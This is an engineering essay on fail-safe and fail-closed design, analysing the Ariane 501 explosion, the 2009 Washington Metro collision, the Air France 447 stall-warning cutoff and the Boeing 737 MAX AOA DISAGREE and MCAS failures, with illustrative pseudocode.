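| about 37 s | The flight computer swings the nozzles to their limits |
| 39 s | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 s | The alignment function would have ended |

The booster nozzles turned to their limit, six degrees according to Furniss, to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket swung round until the air struck it at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the force tore the boosters from the central stage.

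The self-destruct system then worked as intended. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the rupture of the electrical links between the boosters and the central stage triggered it. Losing the connection was enough, so no component had to send a signal that the rocket had broken up.

There is little doubt about this sequence. Searchers recovered both inertial units, and investigators read their saved records. When engineers later ran the units' software with the flight's actual trajectory, it failed in the same way.

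### Why nobody had protected the conversion

A program can make such a conversion safe by first testing whether the number fits and handling the case where it doesn't. But each test takes processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, so the engineers protected only some conversions. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they reasoned that those three either had a physical limit or stayed well within the safe range.

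This was true of BH on Ariane 4, whose inertial unit Ariane 5 had inherited almost unchanged. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the three unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no justification for leaving the variables unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble spotting the assumption.

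A ground test could have exposed the fault. Engineers can mount an inertial unit on a turntable, feed it simulated acceleration signals and run it through a whole flight, but nobody did this with the Ariane 5 trajectory. The project did simulate complete missions at a separate facility, but with software models in place of the two inertial units. It had originally planned to use the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because they were supposedly already fully qualified and partly because the facility could not generate precise enough test signals. Lions accepted that the technical arguments were valid but thought a less precise test of the real equipment would have been better.

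So the project did not know whether BH would stay in range on Ariane 5, and it treated that unknown as a pass. The Board traced this to a view in the programme that software is correct until it is shown to be at fault. The Board favoured the opposite assumption, that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's default to design approval.

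### Why the alignment function was still running

BH had no use by the time it overflowed. Before launch, an inertial unit has to use gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find which way is north. The alignment function that does this is designed for a stationary rocket. Once the rocket is moving, the function processes the movement as sensor error, and its results are meaningless.

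The function stayed on because of a feature designed for Ariane 4. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in the last few seconds, after the units had entered flight mode, a fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the rocket might miss its launch window. To allow a quick restart, the designers let the function run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain control. One Ariane 4 launch used this feature, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets could share software, presumably because nobody wanted to alter something that worked.

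The Board's first recommendation was to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off and to run only the software needed in flight. It also recommended confining an exception to the task that raised it, where feasible. If the units had done this, the alignment function would have stopped, but they would have kept calculating the rocket's attitude (the direction it points). Similarly, in a delivery robot, a crash in the battery temperature check shouldn't also disable obstacle detection.

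### A failure report that could pass for a measurement

The overflow caused the units to shut down, but a separate error made the nozzles move. The active unit sent a bit pattern describing its own fault, and the flight computer used part of it as flight data.

Le Lann (1996), a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, treats this as a design fault in its own right in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*. He inferred that the designers had assumed a broken unit would be fail-silent. But the units were also required to report their failures, which meant they would not be silent. He argued that the designers should have listed flight data and failure reports as two different events and given the flight computer a separate task for handling each.

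A *validity field* is a simple way to do this. Each message carries a status alongside the measurement, and the receiver has to read the status before it can use the number:

```
for unit in (active, backup):
    m = latest message from unit
    if m.status == VALID and m is recent:
        return steer_by(m.attitude)

return start_degraded_mode()
```

With this rule, the diagnostic pattern could have reached the steering calculation only if its status field happened to read VALID. A random pattern has a 1 in 2 chance of passing if the field is a single bit, and a 1 in 256 chance if the field has eight bits and only one value means VALID. A checksum over the whole message would lower the chance much further. Zero should not be the valid code, because a dead or freshly restarted computer often sends zeros.

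The last line of the code may matter as much as the validity field. The Board did not publish the message format, but Ariane's flight computer must have had some way to recognise a failed unit, because it was supposed to switch to the other one. It may have recognised the failure, found no working backup and continued with the only data it had. In that case, a validity field would not have helped unless the designers had also decided what the computer should do when neither unit's data was valid.

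The computer could also have tested whether the data were plausible. A large rocket can't turn through a wide angle in one 72-millisecond data cycle, so a sudden jump in its reported attitude is probably false. Le Lann likewise criticised the lack of proof that the flight computer could cope with faulty values. But a plausibility test, too, can only reject bad data, and on this flight there were no good data to replace them.

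Better messages would not by themselves have saved the rocket. Lions concluded that the loss of the mission was inevitable once both units were out. Restarting one was not an option, because a unit cannot easily recalculate its attitude in flight. If the flight computer had held the nozzles still instead of swinging them to their limits, the rocket might have flown a little longer. But a launcher needs constant small corrections, and the computer could not calculate them without a working unit. Le Lann agreed that separating the two kinds of message would not have prevented the accident, though he thought the flaw could destroy a later flight.

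### Two identical units with the same fault

A backup protects against random hardware faults, which rarely affect both units on the same flight. It gives little protection against a design error, because both units run the same program and sense the same movement. If one unit fails because BH is too large, the chance that the other fails too is close to 100%.

Adding more units of the same kind would not have helped. Le Lann points out that a group of identical units, however large, fails completely when something triggers a design fault they share. A majority vote among three units would not help if all three stopped within a twentieth of a second of each other. He proposes using units of different designs or proving that the design is free of such faults. Both are expensive, and two teams working from the same mistaken specification can still make the same mistake. A second team that had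 not been given the Ariane 5 trajectory could easily have chosen a 16-bit integer as well.

Le Lann accused the Board of overlooking the weakness of identical backups and of blaming software engineers for errors in the design of the whole system. The first charge seems unfair, since the Board did say that losing a software function is hazardous when both units run the same software. On the second, he and the Board disagree less than his tone suggests, because the Board acknowledged that the supplier was only following its specification when it made the processor stop. The Board attributed that requirement to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which it is reasonable to shut down one unit and use the other.

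### Testing the best-effort recommendation

The Board's third recommendation was that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". This seems at first to contradict the fail-closed rule. The units stopped as soon as they detected something wrong, as a cautious designer might want, and the rocket was lost as a result.

On this flight the recommendation was clearly right. The Board described the two units as still healthy when they switched off. Their gyroscopes and accelerometers were working, and the overflow affected BH, a number the rocket did not need in flight. The units' best estimate of the attitude would therefore have been good, and even a crude fix for the overflow, such as replacing BH with 32,767, would have been harmless.

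But suppose instead that a gyroscope breaks in the active unit while the backup is fine. The active unit's best estimate is now wrong. If the unit keeps sending it without any warning, the flight computer will steer by it and never switch to the backup. This would be a silent pass, and the old rule of reporting the failure and shutting down would have worked better.

Engineers can get the benefit of both rules by sending the estimate and marking it as doubtful. The status field then needs a third value besides VALID and INVALID, such as DEGRADED. The flight computer would use a valid unit if it had one and a degraded estimate otherwise. This still follows the fail-closed rule, because a doubtful reading is never treated as a good one, but it lets the system act on that reading when having no guidance would be more dangerous.

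ESA's repairs followed the Board's advice. *Ariane-5*, an article by de Dalmau and Gigou in the agency's February 1997 bulletin, reported that engineers had changed exception handling so that an exception would no longer shut down the processor. If the processor still stopped, the unit would freeze its output at the last valid values.

Frozen values are useful only for a short time. Suppose the last valid reading puts the rocket one degree off course, and it is turning back at two degrees a second. One 72-millisecond cycle later, the reading is wrong by about 0.14 degrees, which hardly matters if the computer is about to switch to the backup. After five seconds, the rocket has turned ten degrees and is nine degrees off course on the other side, but the computer is still correcting the original one-degree error. A timestamp on each reading, as in the delivery robot's reports, would let the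 computer reject the stale value. De Dalmau and Gigou do not mention a timestamp or status flag on the frozen values, although they report that the project was cataloguing everything that might travel between the flight computer and the other equipment.

The inertial unit is poorly placed to decide what happens after a failure, because it lacks information about whether the backup is working or whether the rocket has left the ground. It should report its failure in a form that nobody can mistake for a measurement, and leave the decision to the system that receives the report. For Ariane 5, the right decision depended on whether the rocket had lifted off. De Dalmau and Gigou reported that the revised system could halt the countdown automatically up to seven seconds after the ignition command, if it detected an equipment fault while the main engine was starting. The rocket was still on the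 pad at that point, so stopping the launch was safe. After lift-off the rocket could not stop, so the project reviewed what the rocket should do if both units of a pair failed, and whether it could continue the mission in a degraded mode.

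## Washington Metro in 2009 and the track sensor that missed a train

Unlike a rocket in flight, a train can almost always stop, so railways have long designed their equipment to stop trains when something breaks. The engineers who planned the Washington Metro in the early 1970s followed this practice. But on 22 June 2009, one of the Metro's track sensors failed to detect a train that had stopped near Fort Totten station, and the automatic controls sent the next train into it at about 49 miles per hour. Nine people died, and emergency crews took 52 to hospital. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the sensor had missed nearly every train for five days, since a crew had replaced one of its parts.

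### A current that means the track is empty

The sensor was a *track circuit*, a device that railways have used since the 1870s. In the simplest kind, a battery at one end of a stretch of track, called a block, sends a current along one rail, through the coil of a relay at the far end, and back along the other rail. While the current flows, the coil acts as a magnet and holds up a metal arm, which indicates that the block is empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and almost all the current returns to the battery through them because they have less resistance than the coil. If the coil has a resistance of 4 ohms and an axle has 0.06 ohms, only about 1.5% of the current still passes through the coil. The arm drops under its own weight, and the signal behind the train turns red.

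Many faults have the same effect on the circuit as a train. If a rail breaks, a wire comes loose or the battery goes flat, the current no longer reaches the coil and the arm drops. Trains then stop for an empty block, which is a nuisance but doesn't cause a collision.

An engineer could instead wire the circuit so that a train completed it and a current meant "occupied". This would work just as well when nothing was broken, but with a flat battery the circuit would miss every train. The usual track circuit is fail-closed because it requires positive evidence that the block is empty.

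### The Metro's audio-frequency circuits

The Metro had about 3,000 track circuits, for blocks between 39 and 1,565 feet long. They used an alternating current of between 2,100 and 3,900 cycles per second instead of a steady current. A transmitter in a nearby control room switched this signal on and off in a regular code. An *impedance bond*, a device mounted between the rails, fed the signal into the track, and another bond at the far end of the block sent whatever signal reached it to a receiver in the control room. The receiver raised the relay arm only if the signal was strong enough and had the right frequency and code, which helped it reject stray currents.

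But the transmitter and receiver both contained amplifiers, sat in the same metal racks, and shared a power supply. A signal could therefore get from one to the other without passing through the rails.

The automatic controls used the track circuits to decide how fast each train could go. They sent a speed command through the rails to every train they detected, and a train that received no command stopped. Stopping without a command was a second fail-closed rule, and it contributed to the accident.

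### The collision

During the afternoon rush hour, trains 110, 214 and 112 were following one another south towards Fort Totten. The driver of train 214 was operating it manually, against the Metro's rules, and had been slowing down for the train ahead. He entered block B2-304 at about 25 mph, although the controls allowed 45. The track circuit failed to detect his train, so the controls sent it no speed command, and it stopped. The block was 738 feet long and the six-car train about 450 feet, so the whole train fitted inside. The driver assumed he was waiting for train 110 to leave the station.

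Train 112 was running automatically. At 4:56:41 p.m., while the controls could still detect train 214, it received a command of 0 mph and stopped. Thirty-nine seconds later, with train 214 no longer detected, the command returned to 55 mph and train 112 accelerated into a curve. Its driver could not see all of train 214, which was stopped, until she was 470 feet away. Even if she had braked then, she would have hit it at about 24 mph. She pressed the emergency brake, but too late. The collision crushed 63 feet of her train's leading car, about 84% of its length, and killed her and eight passengers.

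A fail-closed rule stopped train 214 in the one block where the controls could not detect it. Earlier trains had also lost their speed commands there, but they were moving fast enough to coast into the next block, where a working circuit detected them and the commands returned. On the normal timetable, more than 1,000 trains passed through in those five days. The NTSB found no record of a driver reporting the problem and noted that brief losses of speed commands were common. The fault was most dangerous in heavy traffic, when a train was more likely to enter the block slowly and to have another close behind.

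### A fault that looked like a healthy signal

The false signal came from an amplifier in the transmitter that produced an unwanted signal of its own, known as *parasitic oscillation*. Its output transistors gave off short bursts whenever the intended signal reached a certain strength, and the bursts travelled through the metal rack to the receiver. The code could screen out unrelated interference, but the coded signal triggered these bursts, so they came and went in step with the code and the receiver treated them as the signal from the rails.

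The crew had replaced the impedance bond at the transmitting end of B2-304 during the night of 16–17 June. The relay arm then would not rise, so the empty block showed as occupied. The crew raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which made the arm rise but also made the bursts strong enough to hide trains. When investigators later varied the power, the oscillation hid trains at 55% but not at 30% or 60%, so there was no simple limit that the crew could have stayed below.

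The NTSB rejected some technicians' view that the new bond, which came from a different manufacturer than the transmitter and receiver, was to blame. The oscillation appeared with either manufacturer's bond, and even when investigators replaced the bonds with a simulated load. Tests across the network found similar bursts reaching the receiver in 82 other circuits, all built entirely with the original manufacturer's parts. Another 26 circuits with mixed parts had no detection problems.

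### The near-collisions at Rosslyn

This kind of failure had happened on the Metro before. On the evening of 7 June 2005, a train stopped in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations, in a block whose circuit failed to detect it. The driver of the following train realised that the automatic controls weren't slowing his train and stopped about 50 feet short of the first. When the first train moved off, the second moved into the same block and also became undetectable. The driver of a third train used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet behind it.

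An engineer learned of this only because he overheard a conversation an hour and a half later. He and his colleagues found that the circuit could not detect a train in the middle of the block. They replaced all its parts but never established the cause, although they suspected a short between two cables. One engineer kept the old modules in his office. When investigators tested them in 2009, they found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. The engineer's own instrument could not have shown it. According to the Metro's records, the circuit had occasionally missed trains since at least October 1988.

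The engineers worked out how to test for the fault without knowing its cause. Technicians check a track circuit by laying a *shunt*, an electrical connection, across the rails in place of a train's wheels and axle. If the relay arm drops, the circuit has passed. The Metro's procedure required one shunt, ten feet from the transmitting end. A circuit like the one at Rosslyn could pass there and still fail to detect a train in the middle, so a bulletin of 19 June 2005 added a test in the middle. A second bulletin, in October 2006, required shunts at both ends and in the middle after the kind of bond replacement that the crew later carried out on B2-304.

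Investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor who were all working for the Metro at the time of the Rosslyn incident. None of them knew of the 2005 bulletin. The form technicians used to record their tests had boxes for the two ends of the circuit but none for the middle.

The leader of the crew that replaced the bond said she had tested the circuit in three places and that it had passed. The NTSB doubted that she had tested the middle, because in its own tests the circuit always failed to detect a shunt there. The crew also watched two trains go through and noticed nothing wrong, although the recorded data show that the circuit did not detect the first. A second crew, making a routine inspection soon afterwards, believed it had used a single shunt near the transmitting end, where the circuit still worked.

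Both crews had noticed the circuit "bobbing", or switching between occupied and empty with no train present. The first crew reported this, and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. The bobbing stopped while the second crew was investigating, so they didn't report it, and they didn't know about the work order. The first crew's supervisor told investigators that he would shut down a circuit with a problem, but that "the mentality now is move trains."

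After Rosslyn, the engineers had also written a program to search old records for missed trains. A four-car train is about 300 feet long, so at the Red Line's speed limit of 59 mph it takes about 3.5 seconds to pass from one block into the next. If a block showed as empty less than three seconds after the next block detected the train, its circuit had probably stopped detecting the train too early. The engineers recommended running the program monthly. Managers later said their staff had done so, but a superintendent who asked for the records found none. Even a monthly run would have had only about a 1 in 6 chance of falling within the five days before the collision.

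### Eight thousand alarms a week

The Metro's control centre had a computer that compared each track circuit with its neighbours and raised an alarm if the pattern made no sense. Each week, it raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits that showed a train where there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits that showed an empty block where there should have been a train. On average, there was one alarm every 76 seconds. The Metro classed both kinds as minor, and if nobody acknowledged an alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it.

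These numbers partly reflect a drawback of the track circuit, which has no separate state for "unknown". A dropped arm can mean a train or a loose wire, so the computer had to infer which from the surrounding blocks. Bobbing circuits also produced "ghost trains" on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train that had disappeared from all its blocks for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. This removed more than 1,000 ghosts a week, but it could also remove a real train standing in a faulty block.

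The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know a collision was coming. So many alarms would have desensitised them, and it wasn't clear how they were supposed to respond to one. A tally of alarms for each circuit would probably have been more useful. The worst 100 or so circuits averaged between 40 and 80 alarms a week each, whereas B2-304 produced about 1,000 in five days if every missed train raised one alarm. Repairing the worst 100 would also have removed more than half of the alarms across the network.

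### Faults that the designers did not foresee

A track circuit fails closed when a fault removes its signal, but not when a fault supplies a false one. At Fort Totten, the controls received a false indication that the track was clear. Railway engineers call this a *wrong-side failure*.

The NTSB pointed out that a fail-safe design depends on its designers foreseeing every catastrophic failure. The manufacturer, General Railway Signal (later bought by Alstom), knew that its amplifiers could oscillate continuously but considered this harmless. A 1980 study of how Metro trains might collide did not examine failures in the train control equipment. The manufacturer's maintenance instructions covered voltages and frequencies but included no test that would have revealed the bursts. Rippled rails could also cause electrical arcing under a moving train, which could resemble a healthy signal. The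 Metro's engineers thought this harmless because the arcing ends when the train stops, but the NTSB wanted them to analyse it along with the other causes.

A longer list of faults would help, but nobody can be sure it is complete. The shunt test doesn't need a list, because it directly shows whether the circuit detects something like a train, just as the made-up obstacle tests the delivery robot's monitor. But it checks a circuit only where and when somebody carries it out, and the Metro's routine tests were three months apart.

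Between tests, train movements can provide the evidence. If a train disappears from one block and doesn't appear in the next, it is almost certainly still in the first. The software that set the speed commands could not detect this because it used only the current state of each block and kept no record of earlier states. If it had kept B2-304 closed until train 214 appeared in the next block, train 112 would have stayed where it was. But the same rule would have closed blocks because of ghost trains, and staff would have had to confirm that each block was empty. With more than 1,000 ghosts a week, the Metro needed to reduce its false reports before it could use such a rule.

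### Recommendations and repairs

Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged the Metro to analyse its track data in real time and alert staff to stop or slow trains when necessary. In its final report a year later, it also recommended that the Metro analyse the safety of its whole train control system, test regularly for oscillation and permanently remove the generation of modules that had failed at Fort Totten. It told the Metro to make sure employees understood and acted on technical bulletins, since signing for a bulletin showed only that they had received it. It asked six other transit systems that used the manufacturer's modules to check for the same fault, although Alstom's limited tests had not found it elsewhere.

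After the accident, the Metro switched all its trains to manual driving. This made it more likely that a driver would notice something wrong, but the speed commands still depended on the same track circuits. Between October and December 2009, technicians tested 1,482 circuits for oscillation and found that it reached the receiver in 82. They judged it strong enough to need correction in only eight, which they could fix by adjusting the power, but the NTSB considered the remaining oscillation an unacceptable risk.

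Engineers also began checking for missed trains twice a day, and in November 2009 the Metro started work on a version of the program that would email an on-call engineer within minutes. An email about train 214 would have come too late to prevent the crash, because train 112 hit it about 45 seconds after getting its speed command back. But an email about the first missed train, on the morning of 17 June, would have given the Metro five days to close the block. By 2010 the Metro was considering having the program cut off speed commands automatically, which would need extensive design and testing.

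## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, where warnings were silent when needed

The Metro's staff could stop the trains when they doubted a track circuit, but an airliner in cruise has to keep flying. Many of its safety checks therefore only warn the pilots, who decide what to do. Pilots who hear no warning usually assume nothing is wrong, but the warning may have switched itself off, or the aircraft may never have had it.

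On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic after its stall warning stopped sounding while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Nearly a decade later, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on each gave false readings. An alert that should have told the pilots that the sensors disagreed did not appear on either aircraft.

### Angle of attack and stall

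A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight angle, called the *angle of attack*. Lift increases with this angle up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, so lift falls and drag rises sharply. The wing has *stalled*, even if the engines are running normally. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even though the aircraft is already losing height.

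The angle of attack can differ greatly from the angle of the nose above the horizon, as the last values recorded on Air France 447 show. The nose pointed 16 degrees up, but the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, while moving forward over the sea at 107 knots. Its path therefore sloped down at about 45 degrees. Ignoring the wind, the angle of attack was about 45 plus 16, or 61 degrees.

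The A330 measures the angle of attack with vanes on the fuselage that align with the airflow. It measures airspeed with *Pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack. In cruise at Mach 0.8 (80% of the speed of sound), the normal angle is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning.

### The last four minutes of Air France 447

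Air France 447 was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes. A blocked probe senses too little pressure, so the displayed airspeed can be 97 knots when the aircraft is flying at 272.

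The measured speeds fell and no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight control computers also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, they prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law lacks this protection but keeps the stall warning, a voice calling "STALL, STALL" followed by a chirping sound. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed.

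| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 2:10:51 | At about 37,500 feet, the warning begins to sound continuously |
| about 2:11:42 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| about 2:11:45 | The warning stops after 54 seconds, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees |
| about 2:12:17 | The co-pilot begins to lower the nose, and the warning soon starts again |
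| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The ice had cleared well before the warning stopped. Each of the cockpit's three speed displays was wrong for about a minute at most, and by about 2:11:06 all three were valid and agreed. The aircraft was then slowing and beginning to fall. About 40 seconds later, the measured speeds became invalid again, this time because of the stall.

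### Why the warning stopped below 60 knots

If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the A330's computers treat all three angle-of-attack values as invalid. The stall warning needs at least one valid value, so it stops.

The rule exists because the vanes need a strong enough airflow to point in the right direction. The force on a vane grows with the square of the airspeed, so at 60 knots it is only about 5% of the force at 272 knots. When the aircraft is parked, a breeze could swing the vanes to almost any angle and set off the warning. An airliner travelling at less than 60 knots is normally on the ground, so switching off the warning probably looked harmless.

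But Air France 447 was still moving much faster than 60 knots. Its final descent rate and ground speed combine to about 150 knots. The measured speed was low because the air was coming from far below the nose, so the Pitot tubes no longer pointed into it. A reading below 60 knots could therefore mean that the aircraft was parked or in a very deep stall, and the rule switched off the warning in both cases.

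Marking the angle as invalid was reasonable in itself. It prevented the error in Ariane 5, whose flight computer had used a failure report as flight data. But the stall warning treated missing data as a sign that there was no danger, just like the robot that stops only if the measured distance is below the limit.

syseng68k (2012), an anonymous poster on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, argued that an aircraft stalled at 60 knots is certainly still stalled below that speed. The discussion also cited a European certification rule under which a stall warning, once it starts, must continue until the angle of attack comes down. The designers may simply not have considered the case. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, quoted the French investigators as describing such extreme angles as "never encountered in flight tests, or even considered".

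The warning also had a weakness at the start of the emergency. Its threshold depends on Mach number, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack near the speed of sound. When ice blocked the probes, the computers calculated a falsely low Mach number, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. The BEA concluded that this probably cut the early warnings short. They lasted about 1.3 seconds in total, when they should have lasted more than five. If no Mach number is valid, the system uses its highest threshold, the one for speeds below Mach 0.3, which makes the warning less sensitive in cruise. Using the last valid Mach number would have been more cautious.

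### What the silence did to the crew

Once the measured speed hovered around the cut-off, the warning discouraged the right response, which was to lower the nose. Lowering it reduced the angle of attack and raised the measured speed, so the angle reading became valid and the warning sounded. Pulling the nose up had the opposite effect and silenced the warning. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice the co-pilot appears to have responded by pulling up.

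According to the BEA, the warning's stops and starts also "certainly contributed" to making the captain's analysis of the situation more confused. He returned to the cockpit just as the continuous warning ended, and his two colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything.

The report did not claim that a continuous warning would have saved the aircraft. By the time the captain returned, it was "doubtless already too late" to recover, and the report's list of causes does not mention the 60-knot rule. The pilots had also heard the warning continuously for 54 seconds without mentioning it or recovering from the stall. So the silence cannot explain how the stall began, although it may have removed any small remaining chance of recovery.

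The investigators offered several reasons why the pilots might have ignored the warning before it stopped. The two early bursts may have seemed spurious, and no visual signal confirmed the sound. The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, because he felt it shaking and had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall. An analysis of 17 similar incidents found that many other crews were surprised by the stall warning and tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation.

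In 2011, before the final report, an unnamed source at Airbus told FlightGlobal that "the situation was not ambiguous and the stall was obvious." The president of the pilots' union SNPL said that the probes had triggered the emergency and left the crew in a "totally novel" situation. Both points seem fair. The long warning was clear enough to someone who already suspected a stall, but the crew had just lost their speed readings and had little reason to trust the instruments.

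An earlier missing warning may have mattered more. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but they displayed no message saying so. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. The pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings but never called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator consider requiring a dedicated warning for this condition.

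The *flight director* is a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft. The bars vanished when the speed data became inconsistent and came back on their own when the data seemed usable, which made them look trustworthy. For part of the emergency, they indicated a climb. The investators asked the regulator to consider requiring that the bars stay off until the crew switches them back on, much like latching the delivery robot's stop. In December 2010 the regulator had already told crews to wait for 30 seconds of consistent speeds before re-engaging the autopilot, because two blocked probes can give the same wrong speed.

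### Silent, still warning or "unavailable"

A stall warning that loses its data can be designed to go silent, to continue if it was already sounding, or to indicate to the pilots that it is unavailable. These designs behave differently as conditions change.

| Situation | Goes silent | Continues if already sounding | Shows "stall warning unavailable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked in a gusty wind | Correctly silent | Correctly silent | Message at the gate, of no use to the crew |
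| Probes freeze in cruise, no stall | Crew don't know they have lost the warning | Silent, unless a brief warning had just begun | Crew know they have lost it |
| Deep stall, measured speed below 60 knots | Warning stops | Warning continues | Warning stops, but crew know why |
| Crew lower the nose, still stalled | Warning starts again | Warning continues | Warning starts again and message disappears |

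The A330 silences its stall warning when the data is invalid, which prevents false warnings on the ground but works badly in a stall. A warning that continued would have given the crew of Air France 447 a consistent signal instead of stopping when they pulled up. However, the crew might then be unable to clear a false warning. If a gust triggered the warning just before ice made the data invalid, it could keep prompting the crew of a healthy aircraft to push the nose down.

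When the system cannot tell whether the wing has stalled, an "unavailable" message is the most accurate one to show, but the pilots have to read it and draw a conclusion. The A330's message screen has only seven lines, and on Air France 447 messages were already filling it. One more might have made no difference, particularly to a crew who had ignored a loud spoken stall warning. The message would have been more likely to help on the main flight display, where the pilots were already looking.

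Designers can combine the last two designs and use the aircraft's wheel sensors, which detect whether it is on the ground, to prevent nuisance warnings:

```
if the wheels are on the ground:
    warning = off
else if any angle of attack is valid:
    warning = (highest valid angle > threshold)
else if warning was on:
    keep it on, show "ANGLE OF ATTACK UNKNOWN"
else:
    show "STALL WARNING UNAVAILABLE"
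```

With this logic, the warning on Air France 447 would have kept sounding after 2:11:45. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the angle reading would have become valid, but the angle never fell below 35 degrees, so the warning would have continued. The pilots would still need a button to cancel the warning if the data stayed invalid after a recovery. The wheel sensors can also fail, and a false "on the ground" signal would silence the warning.

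The aircraft could also have detected the stall without the vanes or Pitot probes. The calculation that gave 61 degrees used only the nose angle, descent rate and ground speed. A 30-knot wind along the flight path would shift the result to between about 54 and 71 degrees, which is still far beyond a stall. The estimate would be too crude to show a margin of 1.5 degrees in cruise, but it could confirm a stall this deep.

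The BEA did not choose among these designs, but it noted that having the warning available at all times might be useful. It asked the European regulator to require a review of how the warning works in flight when measured speeds are very low.

### The AOA DISAGREE alert on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017, has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear on the pilots' main displays. The previous generation of the 737 had this alert, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Boeing had told airlines it was standard across the MAX fleet too.

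Boeing also sold an optional indicator, a small dial showing the angle of attack itself. The alert was supposed to work without it. But the display software delivered to Boeing linked the two, as Boeing explained in a statement of 5 May 2019, reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*. In simplified form:

```
intended:   if the vanes disagree: show alert
delivered:  if the vanes disagree and the indicator is fitted: show alert
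```

Most airlines had not bought the indicator. In its final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, the US House Transportation Committee found that the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet, although it had been certified as a standard feature, according to Business Jet Traveler.

Pilots could not discover this in normal flying because the message appears only when the vanes disagree, so an aircraft without the alert looks just like one whose vanes agree. On Air France 447, the warning was installed and had been sounding before it stopped, whereas on most MAX aircraft the software could never show the alert described in the manuals. Comparing the installed checks with a list of required checks would have revealed the omission, as would a test that fed false vane readings to an aircraft without the indicator.

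Boeing's engineers found the error in 2017, within several months of the first deliveries. The company reviewed it and decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and could wait for the next planned update of the display software. Boeing scheduled that update for 2020 and kept delivering aircraft. By the end of February 2019 it had delivered more than 370, according to Boeing's *737 MAX Updates*. If 80% of those lacked the indicator, about 300 had no working alert.

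Boeing did not tell the airlines or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the alert was missing until after the first crash. Africanews' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA for 13 months* (2019) reported that, according to an FAA official who spoke to Reuters, Boeing waited 13 months before informing the agency in November 2018. This was an unusually literal silent pass, because the people relying on the check did not know it was missing, even though Boeing did.

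### MCAS and its single sensor

Repairing the alert would not have fixed the more basic fault, which was that a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down based on a reading from one vane. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to lift the nose at high angles of attack. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack appeared too high.

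MCAS read only one of the two vanes on each flight and did not check it against the other. On 29 October 2018, the left vane on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. Each time the pilots raised the nose, MCAS pushed it down again, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to more than 70 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

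A disagreement of 21 degrees means at least one vane is wrong, so the true angle is unknown until something else identifies the faulty one. MCAS treated the high reading as true. The MAX's display software could compare the vanes, but it could only alert the pilots. Even on aircraft with the optional indicator and a working alert, MCAS would have acted on the false reading.

Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly if MCAS activated by mistake. In one Boeing simulator test, a company pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, whereas federal guidelines assume four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. Airline pilots were less prepared than the test pilot. The committee found that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from them, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

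### Whether the alert would have mattered

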